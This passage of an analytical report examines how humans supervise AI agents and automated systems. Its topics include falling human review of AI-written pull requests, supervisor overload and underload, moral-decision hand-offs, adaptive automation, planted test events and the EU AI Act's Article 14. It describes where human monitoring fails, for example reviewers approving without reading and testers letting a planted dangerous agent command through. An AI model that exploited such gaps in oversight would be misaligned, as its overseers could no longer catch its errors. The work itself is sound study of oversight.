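Most programmers who supervise agents also answer for the finished code. They submit it as a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague can examine before it is merged into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of a software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output of merged pull requests. The company gave the researchers its records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, and took no part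 in the analysis.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests written per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that a human approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Share with an automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

Output per developer therefore rose to 2.09 times its earlier level. The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many without comment. By a rough calculation from these figures, the number of pull requests that no human reviewed grew about ninefold.

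This looks like overload and resembles Bartolucci and Vivo's model, in which a busy reviewer lets more items through unchecked, but part of the change was deliberate. Late in the period, the company began to send some pull requests through automated review and approval, which was a choice about risk rather than a failure of a reviewer's attention.

He and his colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The merge rate stayed roughly flat (drifting from 91 to 85 per cent, according to a footnote), and so did the share of pull requests meant to reverse an earlier change. Neither rate can show that the lost reviews were unnecessary.

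The merge rate depends on both how good the submissions are and how strict the reviewers are. If submissions get worse while reviewers get more lenient, the rate may stay the same. Reversals are more informative because they come after the merge, but they include only the defects that someone finds. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 changes are bad, reviewers stop half of them, and people later find and reverse half of the 10 that get through. The reversal rate is 0.5 per cent. Now suppose that 60 of 3,000 changes are bad, reviewers stop only a quarter of them, and people later find and reverse only a third of the 45 that get through. The reversal rate is still 0.5 per cent, but the number of undiscovered defects has risen from 5 to 30.

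These numbers are invented, but He and colleagues did look for other signs of trouble. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix within two weeks than with a new feature. But the researchers estimate that in April 2026 bug fixes per developer were up 2.6 times, while all pull requests were up 1.8 times. They cannot tell whether the extra fixes repaired old defects or new ones. They present the flat rates as evidence against a sudden collapse, and warn that the measures miss incidents, maintainability and undiscovered defects. The measures are especially likely to miss a privacy problem, because software that records too much about its users may run perfectly and give nobody a reason to reverse the change.

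Reviewers took care with the AI-written code they read. Allowing for size, AI-labelled pull requests received about 9 per cent more human comments than the same author's other work that month, and took about 20 per cent longer from first review to merge. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an earlier analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found 11.8 per cent more rounds of review for AI-generated code. Overall, reviewers' attention seems to have become thinner, with some items getting plenty and others none.

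Review is similarly uneven in open-source projects. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests people wrote with AI closed without an explicit review, and that contributors with little ownership of the code got theirs approved faster than core members did. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. Human review was less common for AI-written changes, by 8.1 percentage points at the median, but the gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so prolific contributors may account for it. Among those the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50 per cent before agents were in use to below 30 per cent. Fleet operators already received less review than other contributors, so agents explain only part of the difference.

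### Surveys of mental fatigue

Workers can report in surveys how the work feels, which logs cannot record. For *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"*, Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,488 workers in the United States for the Boston Consulting Group. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), the central question was whether people had ever had mental fatigue from excessive use or oversight of AI tools "beyond one's cognitive capacity". Of those who used AI, 14 per cent said yes.

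The question is a poor measure of how common overload is. It covers any time in the past, so one bad afternoon counts as much as a daily problem. It also requires people to diagnose the cause of their own tiredness. Someone worn out by a dull day of approving requests could reasonably answer yes because they are tired, or no because the work never exceeded their capacity.

In a survey described in The Decoder's *Study warns of "AI Brain Fry" as workers hit cognitive limits*, people whose jobs required a lot of oversight reported 12 per cent more mental fatigue and 19 per cent more information overload than other workers. Perceived productivity peaked at three AI tools used at once and dropped beyond four. This resembles the inverted U, but people who use five tools may have harder jobs, and they were rating their own productivity. Those who reported "brain fry" also reported 39 per cent more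 major errors, but the survey could not check the errors, and exhausted people may remember more of them.

ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI* gives rates of 26 per cent in marketing, 18 per cent in software development and about 9 per cent in management. If supervising agents were the main cause, one might expect software developers to have the highest rate, since they were among the earliest to use agents heavily. Marketing staff may be tired from producing and rewriting text with AI, which is not supervision in the sense used here. The consulting firm also advises companies on adopting AI, as The Decoder points out, and so has a commercial interest in problems of this kind.

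### Idle and overloaded in the same job

A single score for the day would hide much of the variation in these supervisors' workload. Half of Claude Code's turns last less than about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes. Suppose a developer starts three agents that each work for 45 minutes and then hand over changes that take 15 minutes to check. The developer has nothing to do until all three finish together, and the last set of changes then waits half an hour for attention. Over the whole 90 minutes, the developer is busy half the time, which looks comfortable, but the developer is idle for the first 45 minutes and fully occupied for the rest.

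Remote assistants can have the same experience on a larger scale. When a power cut knocked out traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, many of Waymo's driverless cars sent confirmation requests at about the same time. The company said the spike created a backlog and delayed some responses. The average number of cars per assistant is a poor measure of workload during such a spike.

Permission requests can cause overload and underload at once. Anthropic says that they ask developers for dozens or hundreds of decisions a day, which is a quantitative overload, while most of the commands are so routine that reading them is a qualitative underload. Mitchell and colleagues cite self-reports that describe the work as "stultifying" and as babysitting. Giving a developer fewer agents would reduce the number of requests but would not make them more interesting.

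The timing of a morally sensitive event then determines which failure is more likely. If an agent starts sending customers' details to an outside company twenty minutes into a long turn, the developer has plenty of capacity to stop it but is probably reading something else. If the transfer is instead written into the code that arrives at the end, the developer will have it on the screen, but two more sets of changes will be waiting for review.

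## Remedies that have been tested

The idle developer in the last example could take on another task for the 45 minutes, but might still be absorbed in it when the agents finish. Many remedies similarly move a supervisor away from underload and towards overload, or the reverse, so a trial that measures only one of the two can make a remedy look better than it is.

### Watching for less, or standing by

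Van der Waa and colleagues accept that their "human moral decision maker" design may demand too much of people. In one alternative they propose, "supported moral decision-making", the human no longer follows the work and watches only for morally sensitive situations. When the human steps in, the machine explains the moral context.

In one example involving a surgical robot, a complication threatens the patient's welfare and the surgeon interrupts to fix it. The robot then reminds the surgeon of wishes the patient stated earlier and explains how the available options would reduce the patient's quality of life. The surgeon can weigh those wishes against the patient's welfare instead of acting on instinct.

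Van der Waa and colleagues expect this design to reduce overload but list underload as a drawback. They also warn that the explanation may unintentionally bias the human and so leave it unclear who is responsible. Because the explanation comes only after the human has interrupted, it may improve a decision but cannot help a drone operator who never noticed the civilians.

In "coactive moral decision-making", the machine does the work and also watches for morally sensitive situations, while the human is on standby and may be doing unrelated work. When the machine detects such a situation, it alerts the human, hands over the work, explains the context and helps with the decision. The human no longer has to monitor the machine for long periods, but van der Waa and colleagues note that the human can no longer intervene in the machine's work, that the machine's explanation and advice may bias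 the decision, and that the handover may take too long.

The drone operator in the earlier example needed thirty of the forty seconds available. If an operator on standby takes five seconds to respond to a call, twenty to take in the situation, fifteen to decide and five to send the command, the command goes out five seconds too late. The delay matters less if the machine can wait safely. A drone could climb and stay there until the operator answers, but a surgical robot cannot always stop halfway through a procedure.

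The design also means that nobody catches an event the machine misses. If the drones detected moral events as well as the operator in the earlier model does at c = 0, they would miss 16 per cent of them. Eight drones would call the operator about eight times an hour, and about 97 per cent of the calls would be needless. That is a light load, but an operator who has learned that the calls rarely matter may start dismissing them.

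The last alternative removes the human from the operation. People state their values beforehand, and the machine makes the moral decisions. Van der Waa and colleagues consider this impossible with the technology of 2020 and doubt that anyone can elicit values adequately. The triage experiment gives some support to that doubt, because the agent's decisions did not match its users' stated values.

### A firefighting robot that passes on decisions

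Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025), in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, tested a design similar to the standby one, but with the human still supervising. In two simulated fires, 72 participants worked with a robot that searched 14 offices for victims. Each task lasted up to 15 minutes. The robot estimated how morally sensitive each decision was on a scale from 0 to 6, then either made the decision itself or passed it to the participant. Participants could always change this allocation.

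The estimates came from formulas that the researchers fitted to 54 people's ratings of similar situations. For the decision to send a firefighter in to rescue a victim, the formula was:

sensitivity = 6.47 − 0.050 × R − 1.91 × T − 0.48 × D

R is the number of minutes before the building may collapse. T is 1 if the temperature is below the safety threshold and 0 if it is above. D is 1 if the victim is close to the source of the fire and 0 otherwise. When the temperature is above the threshold and the victim is not close to the source, the sensitivity is 4.47 with 40 minutes left and 5.47 with 20 minutes left.

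Every participant worked with two versions of the robot. The less autonomous version handed the participant every decision rated above 3.5, and the more autonomous version only those rated above 5.0. The first rescue decision would therefore go to the participant with the less autonomous version but stay with the robot in the other. The researchers set the thresholds on either side of 4.2, the point at which the people who had rated the situations became uncomfortable with a machine deciding.

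| | Less autonomous robot | More autonomous robot |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions passed to the participant | 71% | 19% |
| Trust in the robot's morality (0 to 7) | 5.8 | 5.4 |
| Trust in the robot's ability (0 to 7) | 5.9 | 5.7 |
| Meaningful human control (0 to 100) | 51 | 47 |

The differences in moral trust and control were statistically significant, with effect sizes of 0.36 and 0.26. These figures appear to be Cohen's *f*, on which 0.25 is a medium effect and 0.40 a large one. Trust in the robot's ability did not differ significantly. Participants also said they agreed more with the less autonomous robot's allocations (0.33) and overrode a smaller share of them (0.63).

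Overrides are an ambiguous measure of agreement, because someone who has stopped reading the robot's messages never overrides anything and appears to agree completely. This may have happened here, since only 38 of the 72 participants noticed the difference between the robots, although one robot kept about three decisions in ten and the other about eight in ten. Of those who noticed, 22 preferred the less autonomous robot and 11 the more autonomous one.

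Participants also took back only 27 per cent of the decisions that the more autonomous robot kept in the sensitivity range from 4.2 to 5.0, where the researchers thought a human should decide. This is one of the few measurements of people failing to take over a moral decision from a machine. It doesn't measure whether people notice that a decision is morally sensitive, because the robot announced its estimate of the sensitivity and who would decide. The figure also depends on a threshold based on other people's comfort, so some participants may have been content to leave those decisions to the robot.

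The control score was the lowest of several measures, including participants' situation awareness and their sense of responsibility. The rating of factors such as time pressure and overview was the lowest measure in 26 per cent of cases with the less autonomous robot and 12 per cent with the more autonomous one. Failure to intervene correctly determined the score in 1 per cent of cases with the less autonomous robot and 19 per cent with the more autonomous one. This looks like a trade-off between having too much to do and staying too passive. But part of the second difference results from the scoring, because the less autonomous robot passed all the sensitive decisions to participants, so they could not miss a case where they needed to intervene.

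The robots also gave different explanations. Some participants saw only the sensitivity estimate, some also saw how much each factor had contributed to it, and others saw the possible consequences of each option. People who saw the consequences took back more decisions, especially the more sensitive ones that the more autonomous robot had kept. The overall association was weak (Cramér's V of 0.09), and the explanations had no significant effect on trust or on the control score.

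Verhagen and colleagues recommend involving people more and explaining consequences to them. That seems reasonable for a task like theirs, in which decisions came up throughout a short mission. It does not follow that the same advice suits a drone operator who goes hours without a decision, because a lower threshold for involving the operator would mostly add decisions that hardly matter. The robot's autonomy also did not affect the share of victims the teams rescued, which ranged from 82 to 100 per cent.

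### Deciding before take-off

Under prior control, operators make decisions before the operation, so they don't have to make them in forty seconds while watching other feeds. In an example from van Diggelen and colleagues, an operator rules out low flight over civilians before take-off. The operator can spend an afternoon on that decision and consult a lawyer or the people who live there.

To follow the rule "Do not fly low over civilians", the drone now has to recognise civilians itself. Van Diggelen and colleagues discuss how much interpretation a machine can do before it is making the moral decision itself. A guided torpedo carries out a decision that people made when they launched it. An intelligent mine that explodes when it recognises a type of ship by its sound has more room for error. A vessel programmed to attack whatever it classifies as a threat has even more. The drone's rule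 is somewhere in the middle, since the drone has to tell a civilian from a fighter in ordinary clothes.

Restricting where a machine operates can reduce the need for interpretation. Van Diggelen and colleagues cite Goalkeeper, a naval gun system that can fire at incoming missiles without an operator's command. Crews use that mode only in open water against fast missiles, where the targets are easy to identify and falling debris does less harm. A surveillance drone over a town can't be restricted to such a simple setting.

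The effect on load depends on which events the rules settle. In the earlier model, an operator with eight drones handled 55 per cent of events late. If prior rules settled half of all events, that would fall to 17 per cent. If the settled events were all routine, sensitive events would be about twice as common among those that remained, which should make the operator readier to intervene. But the rules might mainly settle the moral problems that planners can foresee, leaving the operator with even fewer sensitive events, and the most unusual ones.

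Rules also give the operator a good reason to assume that someone has already dealt with the moral questions a flight raises. The drivers on Volvo's track trusted the car to avoid the obstacle. Similarly, an operator who knows the drone has a rule about civilians may watch it fly low over a courtyard and conclude that the people there don't count.

Van Diggelen and colleagues came to favour more prior control after their trial with eight soldiers. The soldiers walked on a treadmill through a virtual town where an explosion, which could have been an accident or an attack, had damaged a block of flats. Each team had three soldiers and five unarmed, dog-shaped robots. One team searched for victims, while another secretly gathered information on possible attackers. The robots sometimes worked out of sight, searched a house, helped to sort the injured or lost their connection.

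Because some of the soldiers did not want control if it meant more workload, the researchers added a requirement to limit communication and suggested prior control as a way to meet it. At a workshop a week later, the soldiers pointed out that missions seldom go according to plan. They wanted robots that could follow instructions prepared for various "what-if" scenarios. The trial did not compare prior control with anything else or measure whether the soldiers missed fewer moral problems.

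### Giving the task back for ten minutes

Prior control reduces what people must do during the operation, but a bored supervisor may need more to do. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested whether a short spell of manual work would help. Participants steered and managed fuel in a flight simulator while a computer monitored the engines, as in the earlier experiments on complacency. Halfway through the second of three 30-minute sessions, one group took over the engine task for ten minutes. In another group, only people who had been monitoring poorly took it over.

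For the first 40 minutes, all participants detected few of the computer's failures. Two groups then did the engine task manually for ten minutes, while it stayed automated for a control group. Once the computer resumed the task, both manual groups detected significantly more failures than before. This suggests that ten minutes of manual work can improve monitoring even after the task is automated again.

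Jones (2007), in *Effect of Repeated Function Allocation and Reliability on Automation Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, tested shorter and more frequent periods of manual control. Fifty-four students did four 25-minute sessions, and half of them took over the task from the automation for five minutes at intervals of about 20 minutes. That half detected more malfunctions, and detected them faster, during manual control, but the benefit disappeared when the automation resumed. Five minutes may be too short, or the lasting benefit found in 1996 may be less reliable than it looked. The study could also have missed a modest lasting benefit, because it had nine people for each combination of group and automation reliability.

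Avril, Cegarra and colleagues measured where participants looked during 90 minutes of work on three tasks, one of them automated. When the automation never failed, participants looked at it less and less. Planned periods of manual control largely reduced this decline. But looking less at automation that never fails is not complacency in the sense used here, because its failure rate doesn't justify checking it. The finding is useful for moral supervision only because a drone can film the wrong people without malfunctioning.

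All these participants had several tasks. An operator with one quiet drone could fly it by hand for ten minutes without neglecting anything else. With eight drones, the other seven would produce about seven events in those ten minutes, each needing a response within three minutes, and the operator would handle most of them late if flying took all their attention. Periods of manual control therefore suit an underloaded operator but could harm an overloaded one.

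Short periods of manual control may exercise the wrong skill. Ten minutes of steering keeps an operator familiar with the mission and the controls, but it gives no practice in recognising when a flight raises a moral question. Having the operator spend those ten minutes deciding how high the drone should fly over each group of people would be closer to the practice needed.

### Automation that adapts to the operator

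Returning a task to the operator on a fixed schedule is a simple form of adaptive automation, in which the machine's share of the work changes during the operation. More advanced versions respond to the operator's performance or bodily signals. According to *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control*, the aim could be to keep the operator's workload within a suitable range, so the automation should do less when there is little going on. In principle, this addresses both overload and underload.

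In *Adaptive Automation*, O'Hara and Higgins (2020) reviewed research on adaptive automation for the US nuclear regulator. They concluded that it generally improved task performance and operators' understanding of the automation. It also helped operators recognise and recover from failures, though O'Hara and Higgins found little research on this.

In 2009 Raja Parasuraman and others tested automation in a task similar to drone supervision. Students supervised several simulated air and ground vehicles with no automation, a constant level of automation, or adaptive automation that started when they began to miss changes on a map. They detected the most changes and reported the lowest workload with adaptive automation. Their situation awareness was better than with no automation, but no better than with constant automation.

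Shaw and colleagues let students choose how much to automate while they controlled three aircraft. Students with more options tracked more targets, but they did not deal significantly better with an unexpected event that the automation could not handle. The second result matters most for unforeseen moral problems. As O'Hara and Higgins point out, the experiment compared adjustable automation only with no automation, so the tracking benefit may have come from having automation at all. A driving study by Itoh and Inagaki has the same weakness. It found that a car that overrode the driver's steering prevented collisions best, but drivers liked it less than warnings or a stiffer steering wheel.

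Sebok and colleagues tested whether automated help works better when it is timed to a person's workload. They recorded people's brain activity during a tracking task, and the computer helped when the recordings suggested a rise in workload. Each person in a comparison group got help on the same schedule as someone in the first group, regardless of their own workload. People whose help matched their own workload tracked better and reported less load. Both groups received the same amount of help, so its timing must have made the difference.

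These systems mostly treat overload, and responding to poor performance in the same way could make underload worse. In experiments by Calhoun and colleagues, the automation took on more work when performance fell. In the 1996 engine experiment, it gave work back when monitoring was poor. Both responses helped in their own settings, even though they changed the operator's workload in opposite directions. If an operator supervising a single quiet drone starts to miss events, a system like Calhoun's would take over still more of the job.

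Measuring strain directly may not solve this. Watching for rare signals is often tiring and stressful even when there is little to do, so a system that treats strain as overload could again remove work from a bored operator. The system would also need a second measure, such as how many events the operator has recently handled.

Rowan (2023), in *Model-Based Assessment of Adaptive Automation's Unintended Consequences*, ran three experiments with 40 people each and found that workload stayed raised for a while after a task switched between manual and automatic control. A system that hands over a task to make the operator more alert, or takes one away to relieve them, therefore adds some load at that moment. If civilians come into view just then, the switch may delay the operator's response.

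Timing is also a problem because most triggers respond only after strain or poor performance has begun. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2024) suggest predicting how well a person would take over and switching the automation in advance. This would suit moral supervision better, because a missed event there may be the first sign of trouble and may go unrecorded.

Nuclear designers have been more cautious. O'Hara and Higgins found that the adaptive systems under development for nuclear plants let operators choose the level of automation. NuScale, a company designing small reactors, wanted six operators to run up to 12 of them from one control room, which requires extensive automation. To keep the operators involved, it divided the start-up into sequences and required operators to check each one before starting the next. It also planned to have them occasionally do some automated tasks by hand.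 The checks are a sensible response to underload, but they are also permission requests, which operators may stop reading after approving many of them.

### Planted events

An employer can also add artificial targets for supervisors to find. Airports do this by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. In principle this counters the prevalence effect, because supervisors see targets more often. It also lets the employer measure how many they miss.

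The earlier model gives an idea of how much planted events could help. If 1 event in 200 is morally sensitive and the operator considers a miss 27 times as bad as a needless intervention, the best criterion is about 1, and the operator catches half of the sensitive events. If nine convincing fake events are added for every real sensitive event, and the operator treats them all as real, the best criterion falls to about −0.15 and the hit rate rises to 88 per cent.

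Needless interventions, however, rise from fewer than 5 to about 39 in every 199 routine events. The fake events add less than 5 per cent to the operator's work, so most of the added burden comes from the operator's greater readiness to intervene. This trade-off may be worthwhile for someone supervising one drone, but with eight, frequent halts and restarts could leave less time for an event that does need intervention.

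The calculation assumes that people adjust fully to the higher rate, but they may learn to recognise the planted events. It also attributes missed events to the operator's criterion for reporting an event. If operators miss events because they have stopped looking, planted events will help only if finding them makes the screen worth watching. In the study of coding agents, 86 per cent of testers let a planted dangerous command through, but the study used the command to measure attention and did not test whether repeated planting would improve it.

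A small number of planted events also gives only a rough measure of an operator's hit rate. If an operator catches 15 out of 20, or 75 per cent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 53 to 89 per cent. An employer who plants moral events has to decide what counts as one. If every planted event shows children in a playground, operators will get better at spotting playgrounds but not necessarily other moral events.

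### Breaks, rotation and watching the watcher

Breaks have the clearest laboratory evidence. In Mackworth's clock test, half an hour's rest prevented detection from falling by about 10 per cent. This supports short watches for supervisors who have to watch continuously. Some people start a shift with a high criterion for reporting events because they know that events are rare. Breaks help them less, since a rest does not make events more frequent.

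Rotation lets the watch continue while someone rests, but each change of operator reduces awareness somewhat. If a drone operator needed 15 minutes to catch up, like some of Bainbridge's plant operators, and could start only when the watch began, half of a 30-minute watch would pass before they fully understood the mission. Having the next operator start catching up before the watch would solve this but take up much of their rest. Alternating half-hour watches and breaks also requires two people for every post. Without hiring more staff, an employer would have to double the number of drones each operator watches.

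Attention monitoring is cheaper. A camera that warned the Tempe operator when she looked down would probably have interrupted the television show she was watching. On Volvo's test track, however, 28 per cent of drivers hit the obstacle even though reminders had kept their eyes on the road. A gaze monitor cannot detect whether drivers understand what they are looking at.

Eye tracking also works poorly when an operator has to watch several feeds. An operator with eight screens is always looking away from seven, so the tracking system would have to identify which feed matters, and a system that could do that could simply flag the feed. In a study described by O'Hara and Higgins, Imants and de Greef found that some eye measures could identify which air traffic task a person was doing and others reflected workload, but no single measure did both. Warnings based on a poor measure would give a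 busy operator another alarm to dismiss.

### What Article 14 requires

European law will soon require many employers and manufacturers to choose among these remedies. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The duty was due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law has postponed the high-risk duties, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, which include some police profiling, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A police drone that profiles people would probably be covered before a surgical robot. The Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes.

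Under Article 14, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The evidence is least encouraging for awareness. Volvo's drivers knew the car's limits and their own responsibility, but many still waited for the car to act. A stop button also helps only if the overseer notices a reason to press it.

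Article 14 sets no maximum number of systems per person, no limit on the length of a watch and no acceptable rate of missed events. That is understandable, since the right numbers differ between a hospital and a police control room. But much then depends on how "effectively" is interpreted, and a provider could supply clear instructions, a warning about automation bias and a stop button without finding out how often overseers miss something.

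The article's most specific safeguard applies to systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. With some exceptions for policing and border control, nobody may act on an identification until two people have separately confirmed it. This should catch some errors if the second person doesn't simply trust the first, but it also adds work. In the drone model, if two operators with four drones each had to check every event from both fleets, each operator's utilisation would double from 40 to 80 per cent, and the share of checks that each finished late would rise from 17 to 55 per cent. To show that its oversight is effective, a provider could run trial shifts with the intended staffing, plant morally sensitive events in them, and count how many the overseers stop in time.
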